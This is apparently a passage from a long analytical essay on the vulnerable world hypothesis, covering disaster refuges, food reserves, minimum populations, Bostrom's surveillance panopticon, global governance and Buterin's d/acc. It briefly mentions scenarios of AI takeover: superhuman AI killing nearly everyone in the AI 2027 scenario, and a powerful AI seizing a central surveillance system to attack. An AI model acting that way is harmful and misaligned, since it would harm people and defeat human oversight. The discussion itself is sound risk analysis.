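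A nuclear war could start fires that send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. A huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could have a similar effect. Boyd and Wilson (2022) studied which countries could cope in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*. In a summary of an early version, they cite, as a worst case, a model in which 150 million tonnes of soot cuts food production by about 80 percent worldwide and by 97 percent or more in China, France, Russia and the United States. Another estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is about 30 million tonnes of soot, and some scientists doubt that a nuclear winter would happen at all.

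The worst case would cross Bostrom's threshold by a wide margin. The world now grows roughly 5,900 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day, much of which goes to animals and fuel. If 80 percent of that were lost and people ate the rest directly, 1,180 kilocalories would remain, a little over half of the 2,200 that Boyd and Wilson use as the minimum a person needs to maintain weight. Even with perfect sharing, that would feed 4.3 billion people and leave 3.7 billion to starve.

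Existing stocks could cover the shortfall for about a year. The world has roughly 900 million tonnes of grain left at the end of a season, and the shortfall would be about 850 million tonnes a year. About half of the stocks are in China, which might not share them. Covering five such years would take another 3.4 billion tonnes, more than the world harvests in a year. At $200 a tonne, the grain would cost about $670 billion, not including the cost of building storage.

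It would be cheaper to use the first year to start producing food that needs little sunlight. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 studies of resilience to global catastrophes. The options it describes include seaweed, fungi grown on wood, and protein from microbes that feed on methane. Factories such as paper mills and breweries could switch to making food, as American car plants switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that low-cost foods of this kind could provide adequate diets even in the most extreme cases, though some people might lack certain vitamins and minerals.

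That conclusion depends on an effective response and a rapid increase in production. The new foods would have to replace about 17 percent of today's crop calories within roughly a year, during or just after a nuclear war. Engineers would need designs in advance, and countries would have to keep trading. According to Jehn and colleagues, only imports from Russia averted famine in Europe after the Tambora eruption of 1815. In the model above, however, Russia loses nearly its whole harvest. Jehn and colleagues also cite a study which found that a nuclear winter could freeze and damage most water systems north of 25 degrees latitude.

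Governments have recently started to rebuild reserves, but on a much smaller scale. Norway closed its state grain stores in 2003 and signed contracts in 2024 to start refilling them, aiming to hold three months' supply by the end of the decade. Sweden's 2026 budget includes money for emergency grain stores. These reserves would help in a blockade or after one bad harvest, but in a five-year winter they would mostly give people time to organize other sources of food.

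### Islands that might keep running

Some countries might not need rescuing. In the severe case, Boyd and Wilson found that only five of 38 island nations would still produce enough food for their own people: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed another 85 million people. New Zealand could get about 90 percent of its calories from just the milk powder it normally exports. Boyd and Wilson later revised some of these figures slightly for publication.

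New Zealand's main problem is its dependence on imported fuel, spare parts and medicines, not a lack of food. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade it could slide toward an eighteenth-century farming economy. Even if plenty of food grows, farmers cannot harvest or deliver it without diesel. Boyd and Wilson propose adding the loss of trade to the national risk assessment and repeating a 1987 study. Both would cost very little compared with building anything.

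Islands have a better record against pandemics. Turchin and Green note in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that strict quarantine kept American Samoa free of deaths from the 1918 flu. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states by location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. A later ranking on 14 factors, reported by Newswise, kept the same three at the top and added Japan and Cuba.

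Covid-19 tested this idea. Jehn and colleagues cite excess deaths of about 65 per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere. But Baum and Adams (2022) point out in *Pandemic Refuges* that two places that are not islands kept deaths very low for two years. By January 2022 Western Australia had recorded 0.34 deaths per 100,000 people and China 0.39, compared with 255 in the United States. Outsiders suspected China of undercounting, though probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

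China also shows how such a refuge can fail. It dropped its restrictions in December 2022, and the virus infected most of the population within about two months, killing more than a million people by most outside estimates. Closing the border protects people only until it opens, so they need a vaccine or some other lasting defense by then. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, after most of its adults had been vaccinated.

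The rankings are rough guides. Boyd and Wilson measure communications by the share of people who use the internet, which is a poor measure for a country whose undersea cables are cut. Jehn and colleagues name Australia as probably the most resilient place on Earth, partly because the literature mentions it most often, and Boyd, who wrote some of that literature, is a co-author of their review. Jehn and colleagues also find that no place is resilient to everything. Industry and isolation both help, but few places have both, and Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target.

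### Sealed refuges

The philosopher Karim Jebari proposed a more extreme measure, underground refuges that people occupy continuously and that need no supplies. He compared them to safety barriers in engineering, which contain many kinds of failure, including ones nobody foresaw. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) worked on the design in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*. They want a refuge to be "surface-independent", able to run without any contact with the Earth's surface. It could make food by chemical synthesis instead of farming, and would have to get rid of heat from people and machines, for example into groundwater or surrounding ice.

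Nobody has built such a refuge for long-term use. The closest experiment was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona that cost about $150 million. Eight people entered in 1991 for two years, but oxygen fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. In a simpler refuge stocked with food, ten years of grain for 100 people would weigh about 230 tonnes and cost less than $50,000. Paying the 100 residents $100,000 a year each would cost $10 million annually, before the costs of digging, power and air supply.

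Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that refuges would make much difference. A refuge would help only if a global catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilization recover when nobody outside could. He went through the proposed catastrophes and found few that meet the last two conditions. Some, such as strangelets or a hostile AI, would probably kill the people in the refuge too. Others would leave so many survivors that a few hundred more would hardly matter.

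Many people are also already in accidental refuges. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. Submarine crews of more than 100 can stay underwater for 90 days, and over 100 peoples avoid nearly all contact with the outside world. Killing all of these groups would take a special effort, and the isolated peoples already know how to live without industry.

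Beckstead sees more promise in refuges after a famine or social collapse. They would add almost nothing to the world's total food or skills, but might hold the only people with food, tools and the right skills in one place who could work together. Even so, he guesses that biosecurity, nuclear security and preparations to scale up food production would do more. Turchin and Green reply that even a one percent better chance of survival is worth considering. That depends on what else the money could fund, and Beckstead's alternatives would also save people in smaller disasters.

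His argument looks weaker against a threat he mentions only in passing, a pandemic that reaches isolated peoples through animals or the environment. Mirror bacteria, which might spread through soil and dust, are a possible example. If the worst fears about them are right, remoteness would not protect anyone, and only sealed buildings might prevent human extinction. Because the bacteria might never go away, the refuge would need to resemble Baum and colleagues' design much more than a bunker full of grain.

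### How few people are enough?

Estimates of the smallest population that could recover range from under 100 to tens of thousands. *World ships* (2020) compares several estimates for spacecraft that would carry generations of people on voyages lasting centuries.

| Source of the estimate | Starting population | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| John Moore | 80–150 | People marry as they do in small hunter-gatherer bands |
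| Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi | 98 | Rules prevent inbreeding and control births |
| Cameron Smith | 14,000–44,000 | A catastrophe may strike on the way, and 10,000 should arrive |

The estimates differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Marin and Beluffi looked for the minimum and left out mutation and other genetic processes, so they call 98 a lower limit. Smith looked for a population that would be safe even after a disaster. When Marin simulated 150 people without the adjustable rules, the population fell to about a third of that size after 200 years, and inbreeding reached unhealthy levels.

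A ship has to limit its population for the whole voyage, whereas survivors on Earth could increase their numbers as soon as conditions allowed. Real cases suggest that small groups can often recover. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* examined 128 Amazonian populations after contact with outsiders. The median population at its lowest point was 108 people, and a few groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. But the data cover only peoples who survived contact, and some of those are still close to dying out.

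The record for animals is less selective. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, studied 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 individuals in the wild since 1950. Of the 51 species that conservationists helped directly, 31 recovered to at least 100 individuals, compared with two of the other 90. Conservationists may have chosen the more promising species, but the gap is very large. Human survivors would have no outside helpers, though they could do some of the same things, such as finding food and planning whom to marry.

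A refuge may need more people for labor than for genetic diversity. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* estimates that a settlement on Mars would need at least 110 people to do all the necessary work, assuming they share it efficiently and arrive with good equipment. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, expects survivors on Earth to lose their machines quickly, because 100 people cannot support industry and perhaps not even farming. He suggests including hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge, along with their tools.

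Recovery would also be slow. At 1 percent growth a year, 100 people would take about 1,800 years to become eight billion. Larger groups in several places would shorten this and preserve more skills. Spreading seeds, tools and printed manuals among many communities is cheap, and survivors would not have to depend on one vault that they may be unable to reach.

### Leaving Earth

A self-sufficient settlement in space is the only refuge that could survive the destruction of Earth. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* suggests reducing the cost by adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway, for science, politics or profit.

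Nobody has yet come close to building a self-sufficient settlement in space. People have lived in orbit continuously since 2000, but the International Space Station cost more than $100 billion, usually holds seven people and depends on regular deliveries. If a catastrophe on Earth stopped deliveries, a settlement that needed spare parts from Earth would last only until they ran out. SpaceX has talked of carrying 100 passengers per ship and moving a million people to Mars, which would take 10,000 flights for the passengers alone.

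For most other disasters, a refuge on Earth is the better choice. Even after a nuclear winter, Earth would still have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity. A base on Mars would have to supply everything a sealed refuge in Antarctica needs, plus much of what Antarctica provides naturally.

### Which dangers would survivors face again?

The next table considers a sealed refuge with several years of food. Its answers are judgments, and some are uncertain.

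| Danger | Would the refuge outlast it? | Could it return after rebuilding? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pandemic | Yes, if nobody inside is infected | Yes, with modern biology |
| Stealth pandemic | Only if the residents went in before the release | Yes, with modern biology |
| Mirror bacteria | Only while it stays sealed | The bacteria might never leave |
| Nuclear winter | Yes, if the food lasts | Yes, once survivors can make fissile material |
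| Easy nukes | Yes, if it is remote or secret | Yes, with glass and batteries |
| Extreme warming | Probably not, since it lasts for centuries | Yes, if survivors burn the remaining fuel |
| Destroyed planet | No | Nobody would be left |

Pathogens that take a long time to cause symptoms are a particular problem for refuges that change their crews. If each crew serves six months and a pathogen causes no symptoms for two years, a new crew could carry it in without knowing. Residents would have to stay for years or pass very broad genetic tests for infections before entering. A refuge that people enter only after an alarm would fail completely against a pathogen like this.

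Recovery does not remove the danger that caused the collapse. Suppose a civilization that reaches a dangerous technology falls with probability d, and that after each fall survivors rebuild to the same level with probability r. The chance that it eventually gets through is

(1 − d) / (1 − d × r).

If d is 90 percent and nobody ever rebuilds, the chance is 10 percent. With a 90 percent chance of rebuilding each time, it rises to 53 percent, so refuges would be very valuable. But if d is 99 percent, the same chance of rebuilding raises it only from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, d is close to 100 percent under the default condition, so survivors would have to organize themselves differently or find a defense that their ancestors lacked.

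They might do so, because they would know what had happened. They could also choose what to preserve. An archive of farming and medicine would speed recovery without including the design of a pathogen, though a society with modern biology would eventually rediscover the design.

### Who gets in, and who takes more risks?

Refuges can look like a way for the powerful to escape disasters they helped cause, and there is some basis for this. During the Cold War, the United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers for its leaders, including a secret one for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. Private companies now sell places in bunkers to people who can afford them. Beckstead mentions that one American government bunker was originally all-male, which would have made it useless for continuing the species.

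Switzerland's model is fairer because its shelters are for everyone, and other European governments are trying to catch up. In 2025 the head of Germany's civil protection agency said that the country had working public shelters for only about 480,000 people, half a percent of its population, and called for places for a million as soon as possible. These shelters are meant for air raids, so they would hardly help in a pandemic or a long winter. To prevent extinction, a refuge needs people who have the right skills and can have children, and who they are otherwise matters less. Choosing residents by lottery from people with useful skills would answer much of the complaint about elites.

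The worry about risk-taking applies mainly to large shelters. A leader who could protect most of the population might be more willing to start a nuclear war. A weak missile shield could create a similar risk, because it helps most after a first strike. A refuge for 500 people on a remote island would give no government a reason to attack.

Refuges could save less if they made people complacent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 10 percent chance that it would lead to extinction, so the risk of extinction is 1 percent. A refuge that halved the chance of a catastrophe leading to extinction would cut the risk to 0.5 percent. Complacency would have to double the chance of catastrophe to cancel that gain, which seems unlikely. But any increase in the chance of catastrophe would mean more expected deaths, because a small refuge saves almost nobody alive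 today. Someone who cares mainly about future generations could accept that trade, while someone who cares mainly about present people should spend the money on grain, respirators and prevention first.

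## What would preventive policing and global governance require?

Refuges and reserves only limit losses after a catastrophe. Bostrom's general answer to black balls is to prevent the catastrophe by giving governments two abilities they now lack. Each state would need to be able to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people no threat can deter. States would also need a reliable way to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake, even if some would gain by refusing.

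Bostrom claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is an additional reason to build the capacity for preventive policing or global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no overall verdict on whether people should build either one, and he says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them already well known.

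### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's actions and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that other sensors cover, including most rooms and vehicles.

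The design has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until investigators need them. Both machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. In one variation, the AI sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the full recording only if at least ten vote for an investigation. Bostrom says he gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a state could use it.

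Officers' ability to intervene in time depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and whether it looks different from innocent activity. Making a pathogen takes long laboratory work with special equipment. Assembling a bomb from glass, metal and a battery might take minutes and look like repairing a lamp. Bostrom thinks that states making full use of 2019 technology could have handled a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

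### The cost

Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, that would be $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1 percent of the current world GDP of around $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019 the share would have been about 1.2 percent, so he may have used GDP figures adjusted for local prices.

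He also thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. This is plausible in a rich country. Where the average income is $60,000, $140 is about 0.2 percent of income, and rich countries spend somewhere near 2 percent of income on police, courts and prisons. Where the average income is $1,000, the system would cost 14 percent of income, so other countries would have to pay for it.

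The cost also depends heavily on how often the AI flags a wearer for human review. If an officer costs $20,000 a year and each review takes ten minutes, flagging each wearer once a month would require about eight million officers, at a cost of some $170 billion a year. Flagging each wearer once a day would require about 250 million officers, who would cost more than four times the whole budget.

### False alarms

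The earlier estimate of one potential attacker per million people gives 8,000 potential attackers among eight billion. The table assumes that the system flags all of them and some innocent people.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Innocent people per plotter | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 | 1% |
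| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 | 9% |

The middle row matches the ratio of innocent prisoners to plotters that Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept. It also matches a policy he mentions of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand worldwide would put eight million innocent people in prison, compared with the roughly 11 million prisoners in the world today.

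These figures assume that the system assesses each person once. If it reassessed everyone daily and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent each time, it would flag 800,000 innocent people a day and nearly 290 million in a year. Continuous monitoring therefore has to be far more accurate than a single test.

Officers could review the recordings behind each alarm before anyone is imprisoned. Suppose the AI wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people, and the officers clear 99 out of 100 of them. That leaves 80,000 innocent suspects, or ten per plotter. But if the officers also mistakenly clear 5 percent of the plotters, 400 go free. With bombs that each kill a million people, those 400 could kill 400 million. With a pathogen that spreads worldwide, one of them would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

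Bostrom suggests milder versions. The authorities could keep people they only weakly suspect away from dangerous equipment, which would work for a pathogen but hardly for a weapon made with glass and batteries. They could also make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. At $140 each, tagging the eight million people in the first row would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the cost of tagging everyone. But the authorities would need some other source of information to draw up the list, and nobody would be watching an attacker who was not on it.

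### What each remedy adds

Preventive policing is the main defense against easy nukes and other Type-1 dangers, but a single state that refuses to do it could defeat the system. Suppose a country of ten million people refuses because its constitution guarantees privacy. At one attacker per million, it would have about ten of its own, and others could move there. If the weapon is a bomb, the ten might destroy ten cities, most easily in their own country. If it is a pathogen that can spread worldwide from one release, and each attacker has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that is governed very well in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Global governance would have to compel the country to comply.

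In a Type-2a danger such as a safe first strike, the likely attackers are governments, and police do not restrain the government that directs them. Stronger domestic control could even make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would increase the danger overall.

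A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could inspect states as intrusively as necessary. It could also keep some weapons itself in case a state secretly rebuilt its own, much as Viscount Maugham proposed in 1945. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists, but this passes over the hardest part, which is disarming the United States, Russia and China. An authority would need either their consent, which the world lacks, or more force than they have.

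For Type-2b dangers such as global warming, a global authority that could make every state cooperate would usually help far more than domestic policing. Neither remedy does much about the hidden dangers of Type-0, although a global authority could keep a careless laboratory from running an experiment that a cautious one had postponed. Bostrom adds that leaders with great surveillance powers might be either more or less prone than today's leaders to the foolish decisions that cause such accidents.

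### Should people build the system before they need it?

Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time if they waited until a particular black ball was in sight. In the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that the nuclear threat was real, and getting rid of most of the weapons could also have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet after decades of effort they had agreed only to limited disarmament. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, also argues that the liberal international order has left the threat of nuclear war unaddressed because it prioritized liberal internationalism and maintaining the nuclear order.

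A greater danger might make states more willing to cooperate, as ozone depletion eventually did, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat. Agreements also take time, because governments have to negotiate the details, set up institutions and win over the last reluctant countries, and by then others may have changed their minds.

Governments could have very little warning of a black-ball technology. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes an article and a popular blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. Governments might then have hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take many years to build. They might have no time at all if people denied the danger, or if officials could not explain it without spreading the instructions.

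Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. This would be hard, because billions of people would already need to own the tags and be ready to put them on. He also concedes that it would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future government could switch on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines that police use compulsory home cameras only with a warrant, and scrupulously obey the law, for many years. Sanchez warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle if people who wanted to misuse it came to power.

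Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that a black ball appears too suddenly for governments to respond. Over a century, the risk is about 9.5 percent. A standby system that could stop four in five of these black balls would lower it to about 2 percent. But if the system had a 0.1 percent chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, it would add a 9.5 percent risk of tyranny over the century. Whether the system is worthwhile depends on which outcome is worse and on the two annual probabilities, which nobody knows.

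Bostrom replies that building the system might not raise the risk of tyranny, because a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a government from rushing through a worse one in a crisis. This argument is reasonable if governments are going to acquire such powers anyway, and he does see a strong trend toward more state surveillance, at least in the physical world. But it gives a country that has so far avoided such powers only a weak reason to build the system.

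### The danger of lasting tyranny

Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who believed everything they did was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would add what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure". If people with a harmful ideology took control of it, they might never allow experiments that could show a better way.

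Permanence matters so much because tyrannies today often end. Suppose a free government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 5 percent chance each year of ending. In the long run, about a sixth of governments would be tyrannies. If there were only one government and its tyranny could never end, it would have a 63 percent chance of being a tyranny after a century. Rival countries make recovery more likely because they shelter exiles and show that other arrangements work.

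Bostrom answers that his argument supports only a narrow capacity to reliably suppress acts that almost everyone strongly opposes. But the surveillance used to enforce such narrow rules could be used more widely, since cameras that can recognize a bomb workshop can also recognize a political meeting. In a footnote, he raises the darker possibility that rulers with an AI police force and robot workers could kill much of their own population without fearing revolt or economic collapse. He adds that they would probably have less reason to, since the police would already keep them in power and automation would make it cheap to support everyone.

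Robin Hanson objects to setting aside the familiar downsides of stronger governance. In his Overcoming Bias post, he asks researchers to look for new disadvantages as well as new advantages. Some extreme but unlikely scenarios, such as easy nukes, support more governance and others support less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He also worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying how policymakers responded to such scenarios about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a tiny scale. He would rather give priority to improving governance in general, so that people could gain its benefits with fewer of its disadvantages. This is sensible, but it does not address a danger that leaves only days to respond.

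The dilemma also troubles some opponents of strong government. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, calls it one of the few arguments against libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. As technologies become more powerful and cheaper to use, he expects that one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. He considers restricting only the dangerous technologies, but doubts that anyone could identify them all beforehand. He also doubts that anyone could identify all the necessary defenses beforehand, and adds that destroying is usually cheaper than protecting. Clean air and respirators are partial exceptions to both points about defense. That leaves him with close monitoring of everyone, especially government officials. He ends by asking his readers for a better alternative.

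### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces many of the people who would destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to forced labor. Years later she receives a message from another planet and replies by inviting the aliens to invade. If real people react to oppression similarly, surveillance could start a vicious circle in which repression creates more attackers and governments respond with more repression.

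The argument is strongest against an ineffective system. If policing stops 99 percent of attempts, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. If a half-built system stops only half of them, the number would only have to double. A government that expanded surveillance gradually could therefore make the world less safe for years before making it safer.

The size of the effect is unknown, because Ćirković's main illustration is a novel. Even in the novel, another leading conspirator is an American billionaire converted by radical ecological ideas. Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan. Ćirković's remedies, resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged, are desirable anyway. But by Bostrom's reckoning, even halving the number of potential attackers would do little to reduce the Type-1 risk. Ćirković presents his proposals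 as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

### Who would speak for humanity?

Other critics question the argument's idea of security. Sears (2020) argues in *Existential security* that governments should make the survival of humankind a security goal in its own right. Pursuing national security, the usual goal, could even worsen the threats to humanity, presumably because each state protects itself at the others' expense. This fits the safe first strike scenario, in which mutual fear could lead states to attack.

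Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn against applying the language of national security to the whole planet. When a government declares that something threatens the nation's survival, it claims the right to use exceptional measures. An emergency over an attack can end because the attack is a definite event, but an emergency over risks, which are only possibilities of future harm, may never end and may spread to everything. They regard Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where this can lead. They also ask who would decide what counts as a threat to "humanity". They fear that a global security elite would in practice act for the most powerful states and call its interests universal.

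Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misread Bostrom, because Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. Bostrom never recommends the panopticon outright, but proportionality is a safeguard only if somebody measures the threat honestly, and the people who run the system would have a reason to exaggerate it. Bostrom also comes very close to what Hobson and Corry fear when he writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose its own solution on everyone in an emergency.

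Their criticism explains why many governments would refuse to join, though it does not make the dangers less real, and they offer no other way to stop a lone attacker with a pathogen. A country that expected the United States or China to run the monitoring stations would have good reason to keep its citizens' data out of them. That reluctance is a practical obstacle even for people who care only about preventing catastrophe, because the system fails if one state stays outside.

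### Collapse without an attacker

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* proposes a fifth kind of vulnerability that policing would do nothing to reduce. Manheim argues that harmless or mildly harmful technologies can accumulate until civilization is so complex and interdependent that some shock eventually brings it down. A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbors. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, so one failure could stop many farms at once.

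If a system needs all its parts, its chance of failing grows with the number of parts, just as the chance of a successful attack grows with the number of attackers. Companies can add backups, but they may not know what they depend on. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers found that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had closed. Companies also spend too little on resilience, because a company can lose no more than its own value, while its collapse may harm many others.

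Manheim acknowledges that he has not shown collapse to be inevitable. His hypothesis assumes that new technology keeps favoring efficiency over robustness, that economic growth does not make backups easily affordable, and that weaknesses stay hard to find. Computer networks are a counterexample, because engineers designed them to survive faults. If he is right, limits on technology, effective global governance, and investment in resilience could help, but better surveillance of individuals would not. His argument also applies to the panopticon, because if every monitoring station in the world used the same software, one flaw could disable them all at once.

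### Safeguards and narrower measures

Bostrom's main proposal for making surveillance less dangerous is "structured transparency". The system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose three of five bodies had to approve each search. If each body had a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive request, the request would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. If each body wrongly refused 5 percent of legitimate requests, only about 0.1 percent of those requests would fail. These figures assume that the five bodies decide independently. If one ruling party appointed all of them, an abusive request could succeed almost every time. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to such a system but leaves open how likely it is in practice.

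Bostrom also suggests starting with measures for the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, license amateur genetic engineers, track important equipment, and require suppliers to know their customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling machines that make it. Whistleblower systems would help insiders report colleagues.

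While only a few people have the necessary skills, vetting them is much easier than watching everyone. If governments vetted the 30,000 people who Esvelt estimated could make a virus, and wrongly rejected 0.1 percent of them, 30 innocent scientists would lose access to certain laboratories. There would still be about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, but the penalty would be a change of job instead of prison. Vetting would protect people only until the skills spread, but governments could use that time to install other defenses.

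Matthew Skene, a reader of Huemer's post, proposed making producers and sellers liable for what their customers do, so that they would investigate buyers. This could work for smaller harms. But no company could pay the damages for a pandemic that killed billions, so the most it could lose would be its existence. Manheim uses the same limit to explain why companies neglect resilience.

Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States has required institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess their staff. Bostrom points out that such rules still focus on samples of microbes, although information and techniques are increasingly the greater worry. He adds that they differ between countries, so someone turned away by laboratories in one country can apply in another with looser rules.

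## How far can defensive acceleration replace policing?

If good defenses contained most attacks, the police would have to stop far fewer of them in advance, and governments might be able to license laboratories instead of watching billions of people. Buterin's program, d/acc, aims for this by speeding up protective technology. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology. Buterin agrees that technology has enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking companies will not steer it the right way on their own.

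The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin wants inventors to work on tools that make protection easier than attack and don't give more power to a central authority. He sorts these tools into four domains.

| Domain | Main dangers | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essentials |
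| Biological | Pandemics | Clean air, fast tests, locally made vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Security chips, isolating programs from each other |
| Information | Scams, lies, manipulation | Crowd-sourced corrections, prediction markets |

The last two domains differ in whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can when someone hacks a bank account, but often can't when someone spreads a disputed claim. For disputed claims, Buterin therefore favors tools that help people judge for themselves. Community Notes, for example, adds a correction to a post on the social network X only when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

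Buterin also favors defense for a political reason. He thinks free and decentralized societies do best where attack is difficult, and cites Switzerland and the highland peoples of Southeast Asia, whose mountains protected them from stronger neighbors. In *d/acc* (2025), he adds that where defense is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. The geographical evidence is thin, and counterexamples include the Netherlands, a free country with flat land, and North Korea, an unfree one with mountains.

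### The center as a source of risk

Buterin cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of the extreme control that some people now consider the only answer to future technology. His main objection is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". Using Covid as his example, he argues that major governments funded gain-of-function research that may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures led to a political backlash. The point about research is the weakest, because nobody has established where the virus came from. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

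Buterin returned to the subject in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. He wants to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Stopping every potential attacker would require a dominant power that watched everyone, which rival states would resist. A powerful AI could also take over such a system and use it to attack.

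Whether decentralized control is safer depends on how far the harm spreads. Suppose one worldwide protective system has a 10 percent chance of falling into the hands of someone who misuses it. If ten independent regional systems each have the same chance, a tenth of humanity still loses its protection on average, but the chance that everyone loses it falls from one in ten to one in ten billion. Decentralization is therefore clearly better if the harm stays within the captured region. But if a single captured region could release a pathogen that spreads everywhere, ten systems would be more dangerous than one, because the chance that at least one is captured is about 65 percent. Each region would then need defenses that can withstand its neighbors' failures.

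### What Bostrom and Buterin disagree about

Buterin acknowledges that his core idea draws on earlier writing about "differential technology development", which is nearly Bostrom's term. Bostrom argues that the order of inventions matters even if people eventually invent everything possible. Like Buterin, he wants better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But he also wants technology that detects secret weapons programs, which mainly helps governments find and stop potential attackers, and he puts more weight than Buterin does on slowing dangerous inventions. Buterin doubts that slowing down can work indefinitely, because whoever cheats will get ahead, although he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

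Bostrom and Buterin also both expect that a world in which attack is easy will end in either disaster or concentrated power. Bostrom concludes that governments may need to build strong central institutions in advance, and Buterin that people should make attack harder. They therefore disagree largely about how much inventors can change the offense-defense balance. Bostrom expects differential development to fail where destruction keeps its advantage for a long time or for good. Buterin concedes that defensive solutions "don't work in all domains" and says nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor. He gives no general argument that an affordable defense exists for every attack, so d/acc depends on the exceptions being few or mild.

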